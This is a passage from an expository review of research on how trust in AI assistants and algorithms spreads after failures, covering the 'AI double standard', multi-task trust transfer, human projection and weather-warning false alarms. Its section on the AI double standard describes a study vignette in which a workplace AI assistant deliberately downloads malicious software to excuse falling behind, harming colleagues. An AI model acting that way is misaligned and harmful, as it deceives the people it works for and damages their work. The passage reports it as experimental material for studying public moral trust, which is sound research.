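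In three further studies, participants read about a failure by either an algorithm or an official, then rated how willing they would be to apply for help from an agency that used the same kind of decision-maker. Those in the algorithm group were less willing, by about half a point to one point on a seven-point scale. The expectation of another error statistically accounted for only about a quarter to 30% of this difference, so most of it may have had other causes, such as not wanting a machine to decide at all. Participants were also imagining that they needed the benefits, and people who really need them may have to apply whether an algorithm or an official does the calculation.

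### One bad AI and AI in general

Distrust may spread further when a machine seems to have done wrong deliberately. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) described an assistant at work that downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. Its colleagues' work suffered and many of them got into trouble. In the neutral version, the assistant downloaded ordinary software and nothing went wrong. Some participants read that the assistant was a human and others that it was an AI. They then rated how likely other members of its group were to act immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7.

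| Group | After the neutral story | After the harmful story |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (720 people): chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Study 1: human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| Study 2 (684 people): AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Study 2: humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In the first study, one bad assistant lowered people's opinion of its whole group, and the effect did not differ significantly between chatbots and humans. In the second, one bad AI lowered people's opinion of all AIs, while one bad human had no detectable effect on their opinion of humans in general. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. But even after the harmful story, participants thought AIs in general were less likely than humans to act immorally.

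The larger change for AIs could also be reasonable. People have met thousands of humans and few AIs, so one new case should affect their view of AIs more. Someone who has seen 2 bad cases in 10 and then sees another should raise their estimate from 20% to about 27%, while someone who has seen 200 in 1,000 should barely change theirs. To show a double standard, an experiment would need to compare AIs with a group of humans that participants knew equally little about.

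The second study also differed from the first by giving the assistant a name, asking about much broader groups, and having everyone rate both humans and AIs. Any of these changes could explain why the harmful story no longer affected views of humans. Neither study asked participants whether they would use another AI. The results concern moral trust, and a person can think less of AIs' morals but still rely on one for arithmetic.

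*One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) comes closer to measuring reliance. Participants in this survey experiment used several algorithms for tasks such as forecasting and sorting things into categories. According to Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, people became less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms when one did badly. The effect seems to work through people's belief in what humans and AI can achieve together, so a bad experience may make people doubt working with algorithms in general, as well as the quality of the next one. Biswas and colleagues themselves studied a single assistant used for several tasks.

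### Trust in the organization behind the system

Distrust can also pass between a system and the organization that makes or uses it. In one of the studies by Longoni and colleagues, people read that an algorithm or a person had failed at monitoring child abuse for one police department. They then rated their trust in a different department that used an algorithm or a person for the same work. Trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 in the algorithm version and 4.02 in the human one, a much larger gap than in the benefits studies. But nobody rated a department without first reading about a failure, so part of the gap may be because people don't want an algorithm to do this work.

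Polls in 2026 found low trust in AI companies. *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (Euronews, 2026) reports that surveys in Europe and the United States found that people trust AI's makers even less than AI itself. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five people in Britain say they are not fans of the big AI companies.

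These polls do not show whether people dislike the companies because of bad experiences with their products or distrust the products because they dislike the companies. People may also dislike a company for reasons unrelated to whether its products work, such as how it treats its workers or how much power it has. Those are reasons to doubt the company's motives, and they matter more when a chatbot gives advice on what to buy than when it corrects spelling. "Not a fan" is also weaker than "I distrust them", and many people regularly use AI that they say they do not trust.

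### When distrust should spread

A failure in one system is evidence about another only if both could fail for the same reason, for example because they share a part, a supplier, training data or the people who maintain them. The more they share, the more trust in the second system should fall.

Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 20% chance that a software supplier tests its products carelessly. A tool from a careless supplier fails the hospital's trial half the time, and a tool from a careful one fails 5% of the time. Before any trial, the hospital should put the chance that a tool from this supplier fails at 14%. If the first tool fails, the chance that the supplier is careless rises to about 71%, and the chance that its next tool fails rises to about 37%. The hospital has learned nothing about unrelated suppliers, so its estimate for a tool from one of them should stay at 14%. If it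 then finds that the first tool failed only because of a loose cable in the hospital, its estimate for the original supplier should return to 14% too.

By this standard, participants in the gauge experiments made a mistake, at least once they had seen enough of each aid to know which one was faulty. The government studies are harder to judge. Longoni and colleagues argue that American agencies build their own systems or buy them from various contractors, so one agency's failure reveals little about another's system. But most participants did not know this, and two agencies can buy the same program, though they cannot employ copies of the same official. When participants read that the algorithms had little in common, they adjusted their expectations accordingly.

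Brand names are a poor guide to what AI systems share. CORA, the skin-disease assistant that physicians tested, runs on a model from Meta. A weakness in that model could also appear in other companies' products built on it, but a user who sees only the names would have no reason to connect the products. Two versions of one company's model can also behave quite differently. OpenAI's hallucination rate, for example, fell between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

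When one system fails, people can also trust the others too much. In the smart home, neither group of students lost trust in the kitchen when the living room began to fail, and they were right, because only the living room was faulty. If the fault had been in software that controlled all four rooms, they would have had good reason to be careful everywhere, and a separate voice for each room might have made that harder to see.

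An operator can also have a reason to stop using a machine without distrusting it. Lopez and colleagues give the example of a processing plant that is safe only when every subsystem works. If one pump fails, the operator should shut down the others too, even while trusting them completely.

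## One assistant used for several tasks

Many people now use a single assistant for very different tasks. A student might use a chatbot to correct an essay and then to plan a trip. If the corrections were good, the student may expect a good itinerary too. Researchers call it *transfer of trust* when experience with an assistant on one task changes a person's trust in it on another.

### Three tasks with a scripted assistant

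In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, 240 American adults worked with one AI assistant on three tasks, in varying order. They judged whether sentences were grammatical, planned a day's travel and answered questions about pictures. Each task had ten questions, for a total of 7,200 trials. For each question, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer. Either way, they then saw both the correct answer and the AI's answer.

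The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. On yes-or-no questions about grammar, 30% is worse than random guessing. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to produce these figures, which do not describe current models.

Before each task, participants estimated the chance that the AI would get the next question right (their *prior belief*). After seeing the result, they gave a new estimate (their *posterior belief*), which served as the prior for the next question. Because these estimates express perceived trustworthiness as numbers, researchers can compare it with the level the evidence warrants.

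### How far one answer should move an estimate

The researchers compared participants' changes of belief with a rule from Bayesian statistics, the mathematics of revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

step = (outcome − current belief) / (n₀ + t)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The weight of the prior, n₀, is how many answers the user's first impression counts for. The count t is the number of answers the user has seen, including the latest.

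Suppose a user thinks the AI is right 70% of the time, n₀ is 8, and the first answer is wrong. The step is (0 − 0.70) / (8 + 1), or about −0.078, so the estimate should fall to about 62%. A right answer would have raised it only to about 73%, because the user already expected the AI to be right. Later answers move the estimate less because t keeps growing.

Before each task, the researchers asked each person what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one. They used the two replies to calculate n₀, the number of answers that the person's first impression counts for. Someone who says 73% and 62% has an n₀ of about eight.

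Participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as the rule prescribes. In the example, the estimate would fall by about four points instead of eight. This result depends partly on how participants answered the hypothetical questions. If people overestimate how much a mistake will lower their confidence, they will seem to under-react later even if their reactions are sensible.

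Even users who followed the rule exactly would not have become well calibrated within ten questions. If the AI gets three of ten grammar questions right, the user in the example should lower their estimate of its accuracy from 70% to 48%, which is still far above the true 30%. Lowering it half as much would leave them at 59%.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) later analysed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67.3% of the reported beliefs did not change at all after an answer. Across all the reports they analysed, people shifted their beliefs 0.494 times as far as the rule prescribes. Among reports that did change, the figure was 0.949. They warn against concluding that people either ignore an answer or learn from it almost perfectly, because the higher figure leaves out every report that stayed the same.

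A person may also change their mind without changing their report. The step given by the rule is often only three or four points, and someone who thinks in round numbers may leave the slider where it is. Reports were more likely to change when the outcome was further from what the person expected.

### What carried over to the next task

Biswas and colleagues estimate that participants whose opinion of the AI was 10 points higher than others' at the end of one task started the next with an opinion 3 to 4 points higher. At that rate, someone who ended a task believing the AI was right 90% of the time would start the next 18 to 24 points higher than someone who ended at 30%.

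This does not mean that experience with the AI caused a difference of 18 to 24 points. Some people may simply give any AI a high rating in every task. The paper's appendix has two further comparisons that help to separate such people from those whose experience changed their minds:

| What was higher in the previous task | Rise in the next starting belief, per 10 points |
|---|---|
| Final belief, main analysis | 3.0 |
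| Final belief, simpler analysis | 4.3 |
| The AI's actual accuracy | 0.9 |
| Final belief, comparing each person only with themselves | 0.4 (not significant) |

The third row is the best evidence of transfer because the researchers, not the participants, chose which task came first. An AI that had been right 90% of the time instead of 30% raised participants' starting belief on the next task by about 5 points (95% confidence interval roughly 3 to 8). This may understate the effect of a good first experience, because by the third task everyone had done the other two and only their order differed.

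The first and third rows are compatible because people's beliefs differed less than the AI's accuracy did. For example, a user who starts at 70% and moves half as far as the rule prescribes would end at 59% after the grammar task and 76% after the picture task. That is a difference of 17 points, and three-tenths of it is about 5 points.

The last row suggests that much of the apparent carry-over comes from lasting differences between people, though it probably overstates this because it uses only two starting beliefs per person. Someone who happened to start the second task with a high estimate would tend to finish it high too, and their start on the third task would then look low by comparison.

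Biswas and colleagues checked whether knowledge of AI or enjoyment of thinking could explain the carry-over, and neither did. They did not check whether people's general tendency to trust automation could explain it, although each extra point on a five-point scale of this tendency was associated with a starting belief about 8 points higher.

A 5-point change in how accurate people thought the AI was would have little effect on reliance. Participants delegated more when they thought the AI was accurate and less when they were confident in themselves. According to the researchers' model, someone with a 50% chance of delegating a question would delegate it about 52% of the time if they thought the AI was 5 points more accurate, and about 59% of the time if 20 points more accurate. The experiment mainly tested whether beliefs from one task carried over to the next, not whether early experience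 counted for more than recent experience. It therefore does not show that early interactions have a disproportionate effect on later delegation, although Pochampally and colleagues cite it as a sign of this.

Outside the laboratory, users often don't find out whether an answer was right. In the study by Jones and colleagues, participants who got no feedback took advice from good and bad advisers about equally often. Users who get no feedback might still carry an impression of the assistant from one task to the next, but that impression could reflect its fluent writing more than its accuracy.

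### Whether users should start afresh

Biswas and colleagues argue that a rational user would reset their beliefs completely when starting an unrelated task, which would make any carry-over a mistake. But this is right only if performance in one task is no evidence about performance in the other. When the same model does both tasks, it may have some of the same strengths and weaknesses in each. For example, a more capable language model usually writes, plans and interprets pictures better than a weaker one.

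How much should carry over depends on the correlation, r, between assistants' accuracy in the two tasks. If accuracy varies equally from one assistant to another in both tasks, and the relationship is roughly a straight line, then:

best estimate for the new task = average for the new task + r × (estimate for the old task − average for the old task)

Suppose assistants are right 70% of the time on average in both grammar and travel planning, and a user has concluded that this one is right 90% of the time on grammar. If r is the correlation between assistants' accuracy on the two tasks, the user should expect 70% accuracy in travel planning when r is 0, 76% when it is 0.3 and 86% when it is 0.8. Carrying over 3 points in 10 is therefore right when r is 0.3, too much when r is lower and too little when it is higher. Biswas and colleagues did not measure this correlation for real assistants,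 so their results cannot show that participants carried over too much.

Within the experiment, the best carry-over of trust was negative, which meant trusting the assistant less after a task it did well and more after one it did badly. Its accuracy was 30%, 60% or 90% depending on the task, so it always fell after the 90% task and rose after the 30% task. Participants had no way of knowing this, so it would be unfair to judge them by it.

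The study also always made the AI bad at grammar and good at pictures, so the 5 points might have come from the tasks rather than from its accuracy. People may have been impressed that an AI could understand pictures at all, however often it was right. The researchers could have varied which task had which accuracy and still let each participant experience all three levels. They note as a limitation that the tasks also differed in difficulty, which may have affected people's confidence in their own answers.

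### Similar tasks

If people reason about what tasks have in common, trust should transfer more between tasks that seem alike. Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* with 32 people, a household robot and a simulated self-driving car. The robot's tasks involved either picking up objects or finding its way around a room. The car's tasks involved either parking or dealing with traffic, such as merging lanes.

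Participants first sorted the tasks by type and difficulty. They then rated how much they trusted the machine to do three of them, using a seven-point scale. After watching it succeed or fail twice at other tasks, they rated the same three again.

Participants' trust changed more for tasks of the type they had just watched than for tasks of the other type. After the household demonstrations, their trust in another task of the same type differed from their trust in the task they had seen by 0.28 points on average, compared with 1.78 points for a task of the other type. One participant trusted the robot to pick up a can because it had handled a similarly shaped bottle.

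The researchers also report that trust changed a little for the other type of task. This is weak evidence of transfer, because they measured the size of each change and ignored its direction, so even a random shift from a 4 to a 5 counted as a change. The comparison between the two types avoids this problem, since random shifts should affect both. But sorting the tasks beforehand may have encouraged participants to think in those categories.

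People generalized from success more readily to easier tasks than to harder ones. In the driving experiment, among people who had seen the car succeed, ratings for an easier task differed by 1.25 points from ratings for the task they had watched, while ratings for a harder task differed by 2.43 points. People seemed to generalize from failure more readily to harder tasks, but this result was not statistically significant.

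Soh and colleagues then built a Bayesian model in which each task has its own level of trust, and evidence from one task also changes trust in others, depending on how similar they are. Similarity is 1 for identical tasks and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. If watching one task raises its underlying trust score by 10 units, the score rises by 8 units for a task with a similarity of 0.8 and by 1 unit for a task with a similarity of 0.1. This model and two others with task-specific trust predicted people's ratings better than older models with a single level of trust for the whole robot.

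A questionnaire on trust in the robot as a whole also gave an incomplete picture. Its scores correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with trust in tasks of the same type and difficulty as those participants had just watched, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in tasks of the other type. When people report how much they trust an assistant, their answers may therefore mostly reflect what they last saw it do. Users can also trust an assistant more with one task than another without seeing it fail. For example, the students trusted an agent less with an email than with comparing internship offers.

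People's views of language models follow a similar pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of how people generalize from one question to another across 79 kinds of task. Participants estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised their estimate.

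For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. Seeing a model answer a question about a television sitcom apparently tells them nothing about its arithmetic. Biswas and colleagues expected rational users to reset completely in this way, although a single answer is much less evidence than a block of ten. Vafa and colleagues also trained a small language model to predict when people would change their minds. It predicted an average chance of 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

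### Judging an AI as if it were a person

Similarity is a useful guide only if tasks that seem alike to people are also alike for the AI. With another person, we can often infer a lot from a single result. Someone who solves a hard equation can probably add, and someone who can't add probably can't solve the equation. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) use the term *human projection* for applying the same reasoning to AI.

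Researchers took 414 problems from school mathematics tests and measured how many adults got each one wrong. They also gave the problems to a 2023 version of ChatGPT, which answered 82% correctly and did about equally well on the problems that people found easy and hard. But the 911 participants who predicted its performance expected about 90% accuracy on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest.

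Some participants then saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on one problem and revised their estimate for another. A success on a problem that people find hard raised their estimates more than a success on an easy one, and a failure on an easy problem lowered them more than a failure on a hard one. The published figures imply that the difference was about 13 points for successes and about 5 points for failures.

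These inferences were wrong for that version of ChatGPT, but participants had little way of knowing that its errors did not track how hard people find a problem. Projecting human difficulty onto an AI would work well if the AI tended to fail on the problems people find hard. The researchers use their old model to show how far human and AI difficulty can differ, not to describe the latest systems.

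People can also keep projecting after plenty of feedback. In another experiment, 117 participants made 60 choices between a human and an AI, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. Humans were better at the easy problems (78% against 66%) and the AI was much better at the hard ones (66% against 23%), so the best policy was to choose the human for easy problems and the AI for hard ones. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box".

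Choosing the AI for every problem would not lower accuracy much. With equal numbers of easy and hard problems, it would give 66% correct answers, compared with 72% for the best policy and about 50% for using only humans. A difference of 12 points on the easy problems is also hard to notice in 30 choices, so some participants may have missed it by chance. Chance does not readily explain why more people missed it when the AI seemed human, though the two presentations differed in several ways.

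Human projection can also make people reject an AI that works well. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. The answers were all about equally useless, but some were more understandable mistakes than others. In the researchers' hypothetical example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on where to install the seat doesn't help, but a person could make that mistake. Advice on the best brand of baby food seems bizarre.

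Trust fell 75% more after the less understandable mistakes. Of the parents who had seen them, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second went on to use it, or about 6 and 15 people. Both groups were judging the same chatbot, and parents rated most of its answers as highly useful. But a strange mistake can be a real warning sign, and people who have seen only a chatbot's failures can't tell how rare those failures are.

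A newer experiment found less evidence that the type of mistake matters. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults an AI's attempts at ten diagrams. One, three or five attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams and earn $0.50 for each success.

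The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. It was $0.23 when the failures were on simple diagrams and $0.25 when they were on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance. On a questionnaire, however, failures on simple diagrams lowered people's expectations of AI more than failures on complex ones did.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem. Dreyfuss and Raux also found that difficulty mattered less for failures than for successes. Their participants saw only one result, while Anthis and colleagues showed participants ten and then told them the overall error rate. People who know the error rate have less need to infer it from the kind of mistake. All the diagrams were also fairly simple, with three to seven boxes, so the difference between easy and hard may have been too small to matter.

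People also seem to have reacted too weakly to the number of errors. If the success rate stayed the same, a participant trying to earn as much as possible should have bid $0.45 after one failure in ten and $0.25 after five. The actual bids fell by only 6 cents instead of 20. But participants had to write the instructions for the AI themselves, so doubts about their own skill may have kept the higher bids down.

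### When a better model misleads

Making an AI more capable can lead people to use it for tasks it does badly. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user who sees the second model solve an advanced problem may trust it with all three kinds of question. If the three come up equally often, a third of its answers will be wrong. The first model can do less, but a user who gives it only arithmetic will get no wrong answers.

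Real models had gaps of this kind. People who saw Meta's Llama-2 solve a problem about income and spending became more confident that it could do a basic sum, but it got the sum wrong. Llama-2 also correctly tracked football players swapping positions in one question but failed an almost identical one.

Vafa and colleagues then used their predictions of people's beliefs to score eight models. GPT-4 scored best for users willing to rely on an answer they thought more than 50% likely to be right, but worst for users who required 99%. At that higher threshold it scored 0.379, while the best of the smaller models scored 0.392. They conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

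This conclusion is weaker than it sounds. At the 99% level, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people would be in a model's wrong answers, and the models differed by only a point or two. The score also barely accounts for the number of wrong answers, so a model can score worse while making far fewer mistakes. No participants used the eight models, all of which are now old.

The problem is not specific to those models. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how an AI can perform very well on average but still be hard to use well, because its reliability varies between tasks in ways users cannot easily infer. It cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that looked similar. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that people misjudge how AI will generalize because AI lacks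 many of the mental processes behind human performance.

Biswas and colleagues suggest that assistants show users how reliable they are at each kind of task. That could help if developers have measured reliability on tasks like the user's. A single figure for "travel planning" could still mislead if the assistant is good at finding museums but bad at train connections. With the cockpit gauges, similar feedback only partly stopped distrust from spreading.

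## Weather warnings and what risk communication shows

People hear from the same weather service for years and can usually see within a day whether its forecast was right. Few users of an AI assistant get such regular feedback. Research on forecasts, most of it on those not made by AI, therefore shows how people react to a source's mistakes when they have a good chance to notice them.

### Forecasts with and without probabilities

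Most public forecasts give a single value, such as a low of 35°F, but forecasters can also calculate the probability of frost. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012), Joslyn and LeClerc studied whether the public would benefit from knowing that probability. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes the experiments in detail.

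In the first, 304 students played the manager of a road maintenance company for 120 virtual winter nights. Each night they saw a forecast and either paid $1,000 to salt the roads or risked a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. They then learned the actual temperature. Those who managed their budget well earned a few real dollars. Salting is worthwhile when the chance of frost is above one in six, or about 17%, because the expected penalty is then more than the $1,000 cost of salting.

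One group saw only the predicted temperature. Two others also saw the chance of frost, one as a percentage and the other as a number of "days like this" out of 100. The last group saw the temperature and a computer's advice, based on the 17% rule, on whether to salt. The forecasts were off by an average of 3.3°F on half of the nights and by twice as much on the other half. The table covers the roughly 150 participants who saw the more accurate forecasts first. It shows how much more their decisions cost per night than the best policy, leaving out luck.

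| Forecast | Extra cost, accurate forecasts | Extra cost, inaccurate forecasts | Trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.14 |
| With percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.58 |
| With days out of 100 | $89 | $320 | 2.82 |
| With computer's advice | $127 | $459 | 2.21 |

Participants who saw the chance of frost made better decisions than those who saw only the temperature, and trusted the forecasts more. Everyone did worse when the forecasts became less accurate, but those who saw the probabilities lost less, partly because only they could tell that the average chance of frost had risen from 25% to 36%. The predicted temperatures were the same in both halves of the experiment.

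The computer's advice did not significantly improve decisions, although always following it was the best policy. On average, participants followed it for three nights before giving up on it. In a later version, explaining how the computer arrived at its advice made no difference.

Probabilities also had a drawback. When the chance of frost was between 17% and 23%, people who saw percentages wrongly left the roads unsalted 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only the temperature. But when the chance was too low to justify salting, people who saw percentages salted less often (10% of the time, compared with 30%). Evacuating can be the right choice even when a disaster is unlikely, so a forecaster who gives only a low percentage may discourage people from leaving.

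### False alarms in the laboratory

Participants may have stopped following the computer's advice because it often seemed wrong. With the accurate forecasts, it recommended salting on 42 nights, but there was no frost on 25 of them. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested whether people would follow the advice more if there were fewer false alarms. The penalty in this study was $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of frost was at least 20%. The computer's threshold for recommending it was 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. There was frost on 18 of the 60 nights.

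| Computer recommends salting from | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations to salt | 56 | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| False alarms | 38 (68%) | 29 (64%) | 18 (60%) | 8 (53%) |
| Frosts it missed | 0 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| Money left if always followed | $14,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Trust (1–6) | 2.33 | 2.63 | 2.74 | 2.76 |

Trust rose as false alarms became rarer, even though the computer with the fewest false alarms gave the worst advice. But its users did not rely on that advice, since their decisions matched it no more often than the decisions of people who had received no advice. With cockpit aids, too, false alarms damaged trust more than misses did.

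The best policy produced false alarms 64% of the time, so a high false alarm rate does not show that a warning system is bad. The rate can be high because precautions are a small burden compared with the harm they prevent.

When participants had only the computer's advice, raising its threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to their trust, their decisions or how often they followed the advice. When the advice at the 20% threshold also included the probability of frost, people followed it more and made better decisions, though the rise in trust (from 2.42 to 2.83) could be due to chance. More than half the frost warnings were false alarms, even from the most cautious adviser, so the experiment doesn't show how people would treat a system that seldom gave false alarms.

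### False alarms and tornadoes

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, and forecasters have long worried that people will stop taking shelter. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Simmons and Sutter looked for this effect in casualties from 1986 to 2004. They compared areas with different shares of false alarms, holding other factors constant. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher.

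This evidence is indirect, because casualty figures do not show who heard a warning or took shelter. Areas with many false alarms may also differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) examined how people respond to warnings. It linked false alarms and missed tornadoes to lower trust in the National Weather Service, and lower trust to a weaker response to future warnings. But the future warnings were hypothetical, and people may act differently when they hear a real siren.

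In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people, within a month of a tornado warning, what they had done. The county's real rate of false alarms predicted whether people took protective action, but not how common they thought false alarms were. It is unclear how a rate that people cannot estimate could change their behaviour. They might react to their latest experiences without keeping count, or the rate might be correlated with some other difference between counties that affects behaviour.

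A later study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Neither the real rate of false alarms nor the number of warnings predicted protective action. Residents again had little idea of the real rate, and thought warnings were more accurate than they are. Surprisingly, those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. Perhaps people who pay close attention to warnings both act on them and remember the false alarms.

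The public has little help in counting false alarms. Trainor and colleagues point out that the National Weather Service does not tell people when a warning was a false alarm, or why. People also define "false alarm" differently. If a tornado touches down within the warned area but five miles from someone's house, the service counts the warning as correct, but the resident may not.

Earlier studies of hurricanes and floods mostly found no false-alarm effect either. LeClerc cites research finding that most people who evacuate unnecessarily for a hurricane would do so again. So false alarms may reduce trust somewhat and lead to some deaths, but the evidence does not support the common fear that people stop listening to warnings.

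Adding probabilities to tornado warnings may also help. American warnings mark an area on a map but don't give the likelihood of a tornado there. In two experiments in *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses*, people who saw probabilities understood the likelihood better and trusted the warning more than people who saw only the outlined area. However, colour-coding caused several misunderstandings.

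### Uncertainty about a number

A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain is unsure about the future. A statistics office can also be unsure about the present, for example when it estimates unemployment from a survey. Officials often leave out such uncertainty because they worry that admitting it will make people trust them less.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this fear with 5,780 people in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming. Some saw only the number, some saw it with a numerical range, and others saw it with a statement that the true figure could be higher or lower.

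People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. One possible reason is that readers can see from a range how wrong the figure might be, but have to guess when told only that it "could be higher or lower". Chatbots usually express doubt in words, which may reduce trust more than giving a range would.

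These experiments measured trust right after people read the figure, and participants never found out later that it was wrong. In the road-salting experiments, people saw night after night when the forecasts were wrong, and those who had seen probabilities still trusted the forecasts more. Admitting uncertainty may therefore reduce trust in a source a little at first but prevent a larger loss later. No experiment here has followed the same people through both stages.

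### Hazards people know little about

People can judge a frost forecast from their own experience, but few can judge a nuclear reactor or a food additive that way. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, asked 91 students to rate the risks and benefits of 25 technologies and activities, their own knowledge of each, and their trust in the authorities responsible. For hazards they knew little about, students who trusted the authorities more saw smaller risks and greater benefits. For familiar hazards, trust was not significantly related to perceived risks or benefits.

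The researchers concluded that people use trust as a substitute for knowledge. But attitudes to a technology could also influence trust, since someone who already dislikes it has a reason to distrust those who allow it. A small group of students also may not represent the public.

Siegrist and his colleagues also distinguish two reasons for depending on an organisation. *Trust* comes from a belief that the organisation shares one's values, and *confidence* comes from its track record. The distinction resembles the one between moral trust and performance trust. For example, a resident might take shelter out of confidence, because the last ten warnings were sound, or out of trust, because she believes the forecasters want to protect people rather than attract viewers.

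The difference between trust and confidence matters when an organisation takes on a new task. A weather service's good record in forecasting rain is weak evidence that it can predict floods, and weaker evidence that it can run a chatbot. Its values are more likely to stay the same across all three tasks. Trust based on values should therefore carry over to a new task more easily than confidence based on past performance, whether or not the organisation does it well.

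### Whether trust is easier to lose than to gain

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy*, argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He asked students how various news items about a nuclear power plant would change their trust in its managers. Bad news had a much larger effect than good news. One of his explanations is that bad news tends to be a definite event, such as an accident, while good management rarely produces one.

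*Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) qualifies this with a later study of attitudes to genetically modified food in Britain. Bad news again had more effect than good news overall, but how much more depended on what people already thought of the technology. The same failure may therefore do less damage to a well-liked institution than to an unpopular one. Slovic's comparison is also hard to make fair, because there is no obvious way to match an accident with good news of equal size.

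The road-salting experiment avoids some of these problems, because people experienced both good and bad forecasts instead of imagining them. Half of the participants saw the accurate forecasts first and half saw the inaccurate ones first:

| | Seen first | Seen second |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in accurate forecasts (1–5) | 2.86 | 2.36 |
| Trust in inaccurate forecasts (1–5) | 2.02 | about 2.0 |
| Extra cost, accurate forecasts | $111 | $169 |
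| Extra cost, inaccurate forecasts | $420 | $412 |

The figure of about 2.0 is calculated from averages that LeClerc gives. When the early forecasts were bad, people trusted the later good ones less and made worse use of them. Good early forecasts did not protect trust once the forecasts got worse. Both results fit Slovic's claim, and they concern people's decisions as well as their trust ratings.

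Another possible explanation is that inaccurate forecasts used up people's budgets, and someone nearly out of money may take wild risks or stop trying. LeClerc left out the last month for this reason, but the problem could have begun earlier. The experiment also lasted a single session, and participants who started with worse forecasts saw only a month or two of better ones. With a real weather service, they would have had years to change their minds.

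### AI weather forecasts

Traditional forecasts come from computer models that use the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change, while AI models learn patterns from past weather. The Met Office, the United Kingdom's weather service, is considering how to combine the two. It does not yet issue forecasts made by AI models alone, although it has long used machine learning in parts of its forecasting process.

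In 2026 the Met Office published a survey of over 6,000 British adults, *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods*. About 80% said they would be confident making decisions with physics-based forecasts, and about 40% with potential AI forecasts. These figures applied to both everyday and important decisions, so higher stakes do not seem to have widened the gap much. TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather* gives higher totals, 87.7% and 49.4%, but nearly the same gap.

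Some of this gap is uncertainty, not distrust. The Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts* reports that around a fifth of respondents did not know how accurate AI forecasts would be, compared with under 1% for physics-based ones. About 45% of respondents expected AI forecasts to be accurate. Among those who had an opinion, the share was roughly 56%, compared with 78% for physics-based forecasts. Edward Pope, who led the research, calls this "rational scepticism" because the public has had almost no experience of AI forecasts.

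Americans seem less divided over whether a person or an algorithm makes the forecast. In YouGov's *Weather Forecasts* (2025), a poll of 1,100 adults, 28% thought human meteorologists were more reliable, 5% chose algorithms and 45% thought both were equally accurate. Among weather app users, 91% called the apps at least somewhat accurate, and 93% of television viewers said the same of television forecasts. Apps depend heavily on automated forecasts, so people may accept an algorithm more readily when nobody calls it one. The pollsters asked about "algorithms", though, and people might have answered differently about "AI".

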